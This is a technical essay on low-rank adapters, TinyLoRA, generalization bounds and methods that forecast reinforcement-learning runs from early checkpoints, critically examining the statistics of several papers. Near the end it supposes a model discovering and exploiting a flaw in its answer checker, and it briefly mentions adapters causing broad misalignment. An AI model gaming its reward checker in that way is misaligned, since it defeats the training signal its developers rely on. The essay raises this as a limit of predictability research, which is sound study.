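LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 8. Then A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8. A maps an input of 4,096 numbers to 8 numbers, and B maps those 8 back to 4,096. The model multiplies the result by the constant α/r and adds it to the output of W. A and B each have 32,768 entries, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers in total. W has 16,777,216 entries, 256 times as many.

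Developers usually start A at random values and B at zero. The correction therefore starts at zero, and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The correction can respond to only eight directions in the input, and it ignores any part of the input perpendicular to the rows of A.

Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced low-rank adapters in *LoRA* (2021) because fully fine-tuning GPT-3 produced a new version of all 175 billion weights to store for each task. LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000, to roughly 17.5 million, and the memory needed for training by a factor of 3.

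### Why a few directions can be enough

The idea grew out of experiments on intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained language models through a random projection,

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a short list of trained numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over the full set of weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length z needs for training to reach a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance, usually 90%. For a RoBERTa model learning to recognize paraphrases, 200 numbers were enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that larger models tend to have lower ones after the same number of pretraining updates.

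A random line in three-dimensional space will almost certainly miss a given point but cross a given plane. Similarly, if k linear conditions define the set of good solutions, k random directions are generally enough to reach it, however many weights the model has. If a model's outputs were linear in its weights, fitting 200 examples exactly would impose 200 conditions, so 200 random directions would usually be enough.

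A low intrinsic dimension therefore shows that good solutions are plentiful, but not that any of them is simple. The solution found by random projection changes nearly every weight in the model. The 90% standard is also fairly lenient. If full fine-tuning scored 90% on a yes-or-no task, 81% would count as success, while always giving the more common answer would score at least 50%.

### Where adapters match full fine-tuning

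*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, compares adapters with full fine-tuning more carefully than most earlier work. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in each condition, since a badly chosen rate can make either method look weak.

For SFT, Thinking Machines trained models on one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, and measured the next-token loss. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity.

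They accept the finding in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset is very large, as in pretraining. This somewhat supports treating post-training and pretraining differently, because an adapter has enough capacity for typical post-training datasets but not for pretraining datasets.

But capacity does not explain all of the results. On a 10,000-example reasoning dataset, increasing the number of examples per training step hurt adapters more than it hurt full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. The choice of layers also mattered. Adapters with 250 million trained parameters on only the attention layers did worse than adapters with 240 million on only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights.

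Thinking Machines suggests that the kernel could explain why it matters which layers an adapter covers. For a small amount of training, an adapter's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning if the adapter covers the layers with most of the weights, because those layers contribute most to the inner products that make up the kernel. This explanation assumes that the kernel describes fine-tuning well, which is true for some classification tasks but not others.

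In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. The first tests used Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, because the Qwen models had already seen pretraining data that improved their math. A larger test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave nearly identical learning curves for adapters of different ranks and for full fine-tuning. With both methods, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to backtrack and check its work.

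### How many bits does reinforcement learning supply?

Thinking Machines had expected this result because of an argument about information. In the RL methods they consider, each answer shifts the weights by

update = (gradient of the answer's log-probability) × advantage,

where the advantage measures how much better the answer did than the average attempt. Once the model has written the answer, the gradient is fixed whatever the reward turns out to be. Everything that the update reveals about which answers earn rewards therefore comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, one answer supplies at most log₂ B bits, or 1 bit for a reward that only marks answers right or wrong.

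It often supplies less. If the model succeeds with probability p, the entropy of a right-or-wrong reward is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always fails.

In one experiment in "LoRA Without Regret", the model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained parameters, and earlier work suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. The paper counts about 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training and predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

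SFT can supply much more information. Memorizing typical text takes about 1 bit per token, so a response of 1,000 tokens contains up to 1,000 bits. Thinking Machines note that this overstates what a model needs to generalize, and that measuring the real requirement is an open problem. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that an SFT example does not indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to learn both useful steps and incidental wording. In RL, features that lead to success are correlated with higher rewards, and the effects of other features tend to average out over many samples.

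The argument limits what the model can learn about the reward, but not the information in the final weights, because each update also depends on the thousands of tokens the model sampled. It also doesn't limit how much behaviour can change, since one bit that makes a model start checking its work could alter almost every answer it gives.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, an ordinary adapter has thousands of trained numbers per matrix. Morris and colleagues went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA, which uses the correction

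ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix, usually the top two. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ, and every matrix in the network can share these values, so the smallest possible adapter is a single number for the whole model.

With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the adapter takes up 26 bytes. These are the reported results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL on math problems:

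| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 (competition problems) | Average of six math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On the six-benchmark average, training 13 parameters recovers about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 recovers 87%. But Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows of their table from another paper, so some of the improvement from 0 to 13 parameters may reflect differences in how the two groups tested the model. On GSM8K, the gain from 13 parameters is 15 points instead of less than 4 if the baseline is the 76% they report elsewhere for the untrained model.

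SFT needed far more trained parameters than RL to reach similar accuracy. In the GSM8K experiments with the 76% baseline, training 13 parameters reached 91% with RL and 83% with SFT, and training 120 reached 95% and 84%. This fits the argument about bits, although RL also trained on text the model wrote itself, while SFT used text from elsewhere.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested a version of TinyLoRA on ten models, using the same evaluation throughout. On MATH-500, RL with four trained parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points, 256 parameters raised it by 16.9, and an ordinary adapter with 81 million raised it by 28.5. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training four or fewer parameters added at most 1.9 points. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Morris and colleagues used for their main result, gained only 2.9 points even from an ordinary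 adapter. This small gain suggests that the table above overstates what training added, but Kulkarni and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which could have hidden gains that depend on longer reasoning.

Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They suggest that the model may already have the knowledge to solve these problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. On either explanation, most of the ability comes from pretraining, so a theory that predicts which models will improve when only 13 parameters are trained has to describe what those models learned in pretraining.

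### Equal scores, different weights

Two training methods can reach the same score with very different weights. Ordinary RL updates are nearly full-rank, so a rank-1 adapter cannot reproduce one exactly. The distance between the two solutions depends on whether most of the full update lies along a few directions. In the earlier diagonal example, all 1,000 directions had the same size, so a rank-1 matrix could capture at most a thousandth of the update's squared norm.

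Equal benchmark scores do not show that an adapter is a reliable simplified model of full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues make this objection, and in their paper's title they call the equivalence of the two methods an "illusion". Morris and colleagues cite their paper among works arguing that adapters change models only superficially. A theory might therefore explain adapters well but mispredict the results of ordinary post-training on inputs outside the benchmark.

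Adapters of the same size can also behave differently in training. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that initializes A and B from the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix instead of random values and zeros. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL tends to avoid those directions. They report that PiSSA gave no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in RL, and that training that forced changes along the leading directions often became unstable and collapsed early.

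TinyLoRA complicates their account, because it changes each matrix only along its leading directions and still improves Qwen models through RL. Perhaps RL avoids those directions when training is unrestricted but can make small changes along them when no others are allowed. In any case, the path of unrestricted training is poor evidence about where good solutions exist.

### Does training fewer numbers make the theory easier?

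LoRA can make the theory harder because it trains a product of matrices. Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss is (w − y)². The curvature of the loss is 2 for every w. If we replace w with a product ba, as LoRA does with matrices, the curvature with respect to a becomes 2b², which has no upper limit as b grows. Many standard proofs about gradient descent require an upper limit on curvature. According to *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, this is why LoRA's convergence has been poorly understood. Earlier proofs either covered only what happens as the number of training steps goes to infinity or assumed bounds on the weights. The paper presents the first analysis of the original algorithm that has neither restriction.

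The product also changes how training proceeds. While B is near zero, changes to A have almost no effect on the model. Their effect grows with B, so the effective learning rate rises even if the nominal rate stays constant.

Some of LoRA's behavior is predictable. Its correction is an average of r rank-1 terms, scaled by α, and each term has the same expected change at the first step, so the expected first update is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines saw early learning curves so similar across ranks that they suspected a bug in their code. They also found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but they have no adequate explanation for this. A calculation from the theory gives a ratio equal to the model's hidden size divided by 2α, which is 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and the α of 32 that they used. They also write that "we can't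 yet make accurate forecasts" of when adapters will match full fine-tuning.

Restricting training to fewer parameters can also make the linear approximation less accurate. Suppose an output has derivatives 3 and 4 with respect to two weights, and training has to raise it by 25. Under the linear approximation, the shortest update that does this is (3, 4), which has length 5. If training can change only the first weight, that weight must move by 8.33. In general, a restriction can lengthen the shortest update but never shorten it, and the derivatives can change more over a longer update.

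However, training fewer parameters makes the linear description much easier to write down. For each output, TinyLoRA with 13 parameters has 13 derivatives instead of 7 billion. Having fewer derivatives doesn't mean they stay constant during training, and neither TinyLoRA paper tests whether they do.

When an adapter has very few trained numbers, researchers can also map directly how its performance depends on them. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced RL with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or compute to evaluate. They tested each adapter on 256 problems, recorded how many the model solved, and fitted a smooth statistical surface to the results. They used the surface to estimate the success rate of untested adapters and choose which one to try next.

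The search worked well for one to four trained numbers. On average, it passed RL's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers, while RL generated about 101,000. The comparison measured accuracy on the model's most likely answers, which the search also optimized, whereas RL trained on sampled answers. The search's overall advantage faded at eight numbers, and it fell behind RL at 64 and 256. Testing ten values for each number takes 10,000 trials with four numbers and 10 trillion with 13, so even Morris and colleagues' small 13-number adapter is too large to map exhaustively.

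Here, having few parameters does make the outcome easier to predict. But the surface predicts only the average success rate on one kind of problem, and researchers have to test real adapters to build it.

### From few bits to a guarantee

Learning theory offers a more general link between small adapters and prediction. Take a single model that someone chose before looking at n training problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its accuracy on those problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). An adapter stored in b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. The chance that any of them exceeds its true accuracy by that much is therefore at most 2ᵇe^(−2nε²). If we set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

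gap ≤ √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The gap is the accuracy on the training problems minus the accuracy on new ones. With 10,000 training problems and δ = 0.05, an adapter of 13 numbers (208 bits) has a gap of at most about 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points, with 95% probability. A rank-8 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers of 16 bits each, which raises the limit to about 6. That limit is useless because accuracy cannot fall by more than 1, but it does not mean that the adapter generalizes badly.

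With 10,000 problems, the formula gives a limit of 0.1 only if the adapter fits in 284 bits, which is enough for 17 numbers of 16 bits each. The argument about bits in RL does not help much either, since 320,000 bits of reward give a limit of about 3.3.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained such bounds for a model with 4 billion weights by combining compression with much larger training sets. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter with RL, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 parameters to imitate it, and rounded each parameter to one of five values. The compressed adapters for math, programming, general knowledge and database queries took 3,426 to 7,987 bits.

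Their training sets had between about 439,000 and 2.5 million problems. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the small adapter's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. Their formula accounts for the randomness of sampled answers, but the simpler formula gives a similar result for math, where 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems limit the gap to about 0.077. With 10,000 problems, the limit for the same adapter would be 0.52. Ordinary LoRA gave no useful guarantee for the 4-billion-weight model, however coarsely they rounded its numbers.

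The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The training problems are independent draws from the same distribution as the problems the model will face later. If users ask different questions, the limit does not apply.
- The researchers fix the set of possible adapters before they look at the training problems. Choices they make afterwards cost extra bits, so Zhu, Alur and Kang add 4 bits for choosing among ten levels of rounding.
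- The pretrained model has not already learned from the training problems. If Qwen saw them in pretraining, the base model and the adapters built from it already depend on the data.
- The score has a fixed range, as accuracy does.

The first assumption matters most for predictability because it excludes the new situations in which alignment researchers most want predictions. Even when the assumptions hold, an ordinary test can give a tighter guarantee. If researchers test the finished model on 1,000 problems they had set aside, they have only one model to consider, so the term with b disappears and the limit is 0.039. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why a tiny adapter cannot overfit badly. It does not limit how the model's wording, honesty or willingness to refuse requests might change.

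### A short description of a complicated effect

Even when a good solution lies in a small set, its effects can be complex. For example, a system could contain two complete language models and one trained bit that selects which of them answers. There are only two possible solutions, so the compression bound is very tight. But flipping the bit can change every answer, and predicting the change requires understanding both models.

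TinyLoRA is less extreme, but it also keeps most of the complexity outside the trained numbers. A single shared number can change every attention and feed-forward matrix at once, by amounts that depend on singular directions that pretraining produced. The 26-byte file is useless without the 7 billion weights it modifies. (Other researchers have found that rank-1 adapters can even cause broad misalignment.)

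Nearly any training run has a short description, because the starting model, data, code and random seed together determine the final weights, apart from small numerical differences between computers. But someone still has to do the run to find out what those weights are. Zhu, Alur and Kang rely on a similar difference between describing a result and producing it. Their bound counts only the bits of the final adapter, so they could train a much larger adapter first without weakening the guarantee, and the bound doesn't explain how that larger adapter learned.

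They also tested each small adapter on the other three subjects, using labelled problems from those subjects to compute new guarantees. The math adapter's guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the untrained model's accuracy, while the database adapter's guaranteed accuracy on math was 4.0 points below it. The two adapters had the same number of trained values and took up 7,726 and 7,987 bits, so their sizes did not predict the difference.

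## Can a reinforcement learning run be forecast from its first steps?

Knowing that good small adapters exist is not enough to predict which weights an ordinary training run will reach. Several recent papers claim to predict this for reinforcement learning. A developer would run RLVR for a while, saving checkpoints, and calculate the rest of the run from them.

### One direction per matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the update to each weight matrix after RL and split it into rank-1 pieces, largest first:

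ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

One study kept only the first piece of the update, scaled it up to the norm of the whole update, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model had 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. The study calls this rank-1 dominance.

Their abstract describes the figure as over 99% of the performance gains, but they measured a ratio of accuracies. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the final accuracy but 96% of the gain.

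Rank-1 dominance is compatible with the finding that RL updates are nearly full-rank, because accuracy may depend on only a few of an update's many directions. In a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the first direction held 19.3% of the update's norm, or about 3.7% of its squared norm. If a 4,096 × 4,096 update were spread evenly over all directions, each would hold 1.6% of the norm. The first direction is therefore much larger than an even spread would produce, but most of the update is in the other directions.

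Lengthening the first piece to the full norm multiplies it by about five, so the tested model moved much further in that direction than the real run did. Several of the next-largest pieces also improved reasoning considerably when Cai and colleagues tested them alone, so the improvement does not depend on a single direction.

Among other things, the first piece seems to change how the model begins an answer. When the base model continued from only the first 20 tokens of an answer by the rank-1 model, its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model.

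Cai and colleagues report that SFT and distillation do not show rank-1 dominance. These are their results on MATH-500, alongside the size of each update:

| Training method | Average update norm | Accuracy with the first piece alone, relative to the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO (RL) | 0.01 | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62.25% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% |
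| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 1.5% |

The first piece always did better when the update was smaller. For SFT, adding the piece broke the model rather than merely failing to improve it. The base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, can already solve many of these problems, but relative accuracy with the piece added was only 2.5%. After rescaling, the SFT model had moved about a thousand times as far along one direction per matrix as the DAPO model. Here too, only a comparison at equal norms could separate the effect of the training method from that of the update's size.

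### From one direction to a forecast

Cai and colleagues' second claim is that the first piece changes linearly during training. For each matrix, they collected the direction u₁ at successive checkpoints and used a regression to find the combination of its coordinates that best tracked the model's accuracy. The average R² was 0.914, meaning the fitted lines accounted for about 91% of the variation on average. This result relates the direction to accuracy, not to the training step.

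A high R² is almost inevitable here because each direction has thousands of coordinates and there are far fewer checkpoints. Even with random directions unrelated to accuracy, this regression would give an R² of about 1/(1 + T/d), where T is the number of checkpoints and d is the number of coordinates. With 100 checkpoints and 4,096 coordinates, R² would be about 0.98.

The quality of the models it produces is a better test of the fitted relationship. AlphaRL, the method from Cai and colleagues, fits the relationship on early checkpoints, solves for the vector that should give the target accuracy, and builds a rank-1 update from it for each matrix. Using the first 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, AlphaRL raised the average over six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the full run. With two other RL methods, GRPO and RLOO, it recovered about 96% of the final accuracy.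 Using only the first 10% of the DAPO run, it reached 46.5%.

AlphaRL also needs the finished run's score, which a forecaster would not have. Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy by comparison with the fully trained model. AlphaRL targets a relative accuracy of 1, so it searches for weights that would score as well as the finished run.

### Do individual weights move in straight lines?

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training, leaving out weights that never changed. They tested 12 RL settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across settings, and 70 to 82% of the weights in each setting had an R² above 0.7.

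Wang and colleagues also measured the probability that each checkpoint assigned to every token in a fixed set of solutions to competition problems, which the base model had written. The log-probabilities followed straight lines about as well as the weights did, with medians of 0.73 to 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while the probabilities of tokens in the middle of a calculation hardly changed.

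"Linear" here means linear in training time, whereas in the lazy regime it means linear in the weights. A model's weights can change linearly over time while its outputs curve. But if both change linearly during training, the outputs probably respond fairly linearly to the weights along the path that RL takes. This is some of the first evidence on linearity from RL on long answers, which the classification experiments did not cover. It is indirect because Wang and colleagues did not compare the outputs with the predictions of a Jacobian calculated at the starting weights.

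A weight can also reach an R² of 0.7 without moving steadily. One that stays still except for a single jump halfway through the run has an R² of 0.75. A weight that wanders at random, with no drift, has an R² of about 0.44 on average, a standard result in statistics. The RL medians are well above that, so the weights in these runs do seem to drift. But the drift need not be large. For an R² of about 0.8, the total drift over the run only has to be about 1.4 times the typical distance covered by random wandering.

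For comparison, Wang and colleagues report a median of 0.426 for SFT, close to the value for a random walk. But the SFT run used a different model (Qwen2.5-1.5B), easier problems (GSM8K) and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the usual rate in their RL runs, so this comparison can't show that SFT in general is less linear than RL.

### Small steps or noisy rewards?

Wang and colleagues argue that the straight lines are not mainly due to RL moving the weights too little for a curve to appear. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.00001, the median R² hardly changed (0.835 compared with 0.845), although accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 42% to 32%. The lines also stayed straight when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, and when they ran RL on a base model that had not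 been through SFT.

They attribute the lines to noise in the reward. In RLVR, every token in an answer receives the same credit, so a correct step in a failed solution counts as bad and a mistake that the model later fixes counts as good. Over many answers, these errors cancel, and only patterns common in successful answers have a lasting effect. The model therefore keeps moving in the direction of those patterns.

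To test this, Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582, but eventually fell as they added more noise. The increase is a little over a third of the gap between 0.426 and the 0.845 they measured in their main RL run, so even if the test is sound, noise leaves much of the difference unexplained.

Reversing signs also slows learning. If a fraction p of the tokens have reversed signs, the average gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2p. At a learning rate as high as 0.001, slower learning could straighten the path by itself, because a run that takes longer to converge spends less time moving around near its end point. Running SFT without noise at a lower learning rate would separate this effect from that of the noise itself.

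Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let g be the average GRPO gradient at the current weights, p the model's success rate, σ = √(p(1 − p)), and v the average gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer, calculated at the starting weights. At the very start of training, g equals (p/σ)v exactly. After the weights have moved by δ, the theorem says that

‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (S + 2β)‖δ‖/σ + 2CL‖δ‖²/σ.

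S measures how much the gradients of different correct answers vary, L bounds the size of these gradients, β bounds how quickly they change as the weights move, and C is a constant that depends on curvature. While the right-hand side is small, every step points in nearly the same direction, v.

Every term on the right grows with ‖δ‖, so the theorem guarantees a steady direction only near the starting weights. Its proof also assumes the lazy regime. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing Malladi and colleagues, although several of the tasks in that study were not lazy. The theory therefore assumes closeness to the start, which the experiments seemed to rule out as the main cause. This is not strictly a contradiction, since a tenfold increase in a tiny learning rate may still leave the model close to where it began. But then the theorem cannot be evidence that RL is predictable for some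 reason other than small changes.

The theorem doesn't support the noise explanation either. It concerns the average gradient, which has no sampling noise, and more variation between correct answers makes S larger and the guarantee weaker. The theorem also allows the speed to change. Under plain gradient descent, the model would move along the same line four times as fast when it solves 80% of the problems as when it solves 20%, because the factor p/σ rises from 0.5 to 2.

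### Extending the line

The simplest forecast extends a straight line through the weights at two checkpoints. Wang and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose as they extended the line to about step 900, then fell beyond that, because small errors in the slope grow with distance.

Periodic re-grounding alternates real training with extrapolation to control the errors. With cycles of 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 in the ordinary run, a 6.1-fold reduction. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps with cycles of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps, a reduction of only 1.6-fold. Re-grounding is more a way to speed up training than to forecast it, because each cycle adds new information from the reward.

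Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use more of the early checkpoints and no further training. Their method, RELEX, works as follows:

1. Run RL for a short time, such as 75 steps, and save the weights after every step.
2. For each weight matrix, subtract the starting weights from each checkpoint, write each difference as one long row of numbers, and stack the rows into a table.
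3. Use a singular value decomposition of this table to find the one direction, d, that best describes all the rows.
4. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along d. Call this distance c(t) at step t.
5. Fit a straight line, c(t) ≈ at + b.
6. To forecast the weights at a later step T, add (aT + b)d to the starting weights.

Wei and colleagues also describe updates as "rank-1", but they mean something different from Cai and colleagues. Cai and colleagues decompose the update matrix at one moment, while RELEX decomposes the matrix's path over time. Evidence for one kind of rank-1 structure is not evidence for the other, because each can occur alone. Suppose training adds 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a matrix at every step. The path is a straight line, which RELEX can describe perfectly with one direction, but the update has full rank at every step. If training instead changed one entry,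 reversed that change and then changed an entry elsewhere in the matrix, the update would never exceed rank 1, but describing the path would take two directions.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models on the MATH dataset for 500 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. They then compared the full runs with forecasts from the beginning of each run:

| Model | Share of the run used | MATH: base model | MATH: full run | MATH: RELEX | Six benchmarks: full run | Six benchmarks: RELEX |
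|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20% | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 47.1% | 46.2% |

RELEX scored higher on MATH than AlphaRL and both of Wang and colleagues' methods in all three models. That is impressive for such a simple calculation, though much of the improvement comes early. For the smallest model, the forecast for step 100 scored 67.8%, and extending the line from there to step 500 accounted for 3.8 of the 23.4 points gained.

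### The forecast weights are not the real weights

Wei and colleagues also found that the forecast does not reach the same weights as training. They compared the forecast and real updates to each weight matrix in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. At step 100, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 and the forecast update was 1.26 times as long as the real one. By step 500, the similarity had fallen to 0.35 and the forecast update was 2.70 times as long.

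By those averages, RELEX's forecast weights are about 2.5 times as far from the real final weights as the weights before training were. Yet the forecast model scored almost the same on MATH as the real one, 71.6% compared with 71.5%.

The straightness of c(t) is also weak evidence. Wei and colleagues report an R² above 0.98 for most matrices and treat this as the main reason to extrapolate, but a random walk with no drift would look almost as straight. Its steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, so two positions on the walk share only the steps taken before the earlier one. Decomposing such a walk always gives nearly the same first curve, a quarter of a sine wave, and a straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96.

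The same calculation, applied to a forecast from the first 75 steps, gives values for the other quantities that Wei and colleagues measured:

| Quantity | Random walk without drift (calculated) | RL run (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the line through c(t) | 0.96 | above 0.98 for most matrices |
| Share of the first five directions' variance held by the first | 84% | 81.4% in one example matrix |
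| Similarity of forecast and real update, step 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Similarity of forecast and real update, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of forecast relative to real update, step 100 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Length of forecast relative to real update, step 500 | 2.47 | 2.70 |

The close match suggests that most of the weight movement in this run was noise that could not be predicted from the first 75 steps. However, the match comes from averages over the matrices of one small model, and real optimizer steps are not independent. None of the three papers compares its results with a random walk.

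Noise alone would not raise accuracy from 48% to 71%, so the run must also contain a consistent signal. This signal probably makes up a small part of the update's length but produces most of its effect on accuracy. If so, extending the line enlarges both the signal and the early noise, but the noise does little harm until the line gets very long. Wei and colleagues similarly describe the projection onto one direction as denoising. On this reading, the benchmark results are good evidence that early RL steps contain a useful direction, but the high R² values add little to that evidence.

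*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling* disputes the linearity itself.

A 2026 paper on speeding up RLVR reports that the rank-1 part of the update evolves nonlinearly. Its method, NExt, trains a predictor on checkpoints from a low-rank adapter run to capture the curve. Wei and colleagues' own comparison is inconclusive. Replacing the straight line with a small neural network raised accuracy from 71.6% to 72.1% at step 500 but lowered it slightly at steps 100 and 200, while a cubic curve reached only 0.1%.

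### Where the forecasts fail

RELEX becomes unreliable when the line gets too long, and how long is too long depends on the model. These are the MATH scores of forecasts for step 1,000, twice the length of the real runs:

| Steps observed | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.3% | 78.3% | 22.7% |
| 75 | 68.4% | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 82.4% |
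| 125 | 71.6% | 50.9% | 85.6% |
| None (base model) | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |

Observing more of the run improves the forecasts for Qwen3-8B-Base but worsens them for Qwen3-4B-Base, and several forecast models perform worse than the model before reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues say developers have to test each model family to find the right observation window. Wang and colleagues recommend tuning the length of the extrapolation on a validation set. A developer who tries several forecasts and keeps the best one gets a good model with little compute, but has not predicted what training would do.

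Extrapolation can also overshoot the run's actual result. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simple form of poker against itself, and its score on MATH-500 rose to 77% by the end. AlphaRL, given the first 60% of the run, produced a model that scored 81%. The higher score is useful if the goal is a better model, but as a forecast of the run it is 4 points too high.

Late in training, RL runs can suffer entropy collapse, in which the model's probability concentrates on so few answers that it stops producing alternatives. Wang and colleagues found that the weights stop following straight lines near this point, but they don't know whether the collapse causes this departure or follows it. If the departure comes first, it could serve as a warning of collapse, but a line fitted to the early steps would not predict it.

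The three main papers do not test whether a forecast still holds if the data or the reward changes partway through a run. Straight lines appear under different rewards: Wang and colleagues found them in a run that rewarded following instructions, and AlphaRL worked on poker. But in each case, the researchers fitted the line to the run they were studying. Wang and colleagues expect that a run that moves from one set of problems to another would follow a series of straight segments, each in a new direction. A forecaster would then need some real training after every change. They also leave open whether the pattern holds for rewards that come from a learned model of human preferences.

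A similar problem arises when the data stays the same but the model finds a new way to earn reward. Suppose that at step 400 it first finds a flaw in the answer checker and begins to exploit it. The first 75 steps contain no successful examples of this exploit, so they don't reinforce it, and extrapolating from their direction would probably not predict it.

All of these forecasts concern scores on reasoning tasks and, in one case, a card game. The researchers did not check whether a forecast model refuses the same requests as the real one, makes the same false claims or flatters users to the same degree. The token measurements come closest to predicting behaviour, but they cover only solutions to math problems. Since the forecast weights can be further from the real ones than the untrained model's weights are, similar math scores give little reason to expect similar behaviour elsewhere.

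## Do side effects follow the change in weights or the change in outputs?

RELEX's forecasts showed that distance between weights can be a poor guide to performance on the task. It might still be a good guide to side effects, meaning changes in abilities that the training was not meant to affect. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) proposes that SFT erases what a model learned from earlier RL because SFT changes the weights much more than RL does, and that the reverse might happen if RL made the larger changes. The rival view is that side effects depend on how much the model's output probabilities change. The evidence favours this view, but less clearly than the best-known paper on the subject suggests.

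### One function, many distances

Take a tiny network with one hidden unit and two weights,

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x).

The max is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying w₁ by 10 makes the hidden unit's value 10 times as large, and dividing w₂ by 10 cancels this. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same output for every input.

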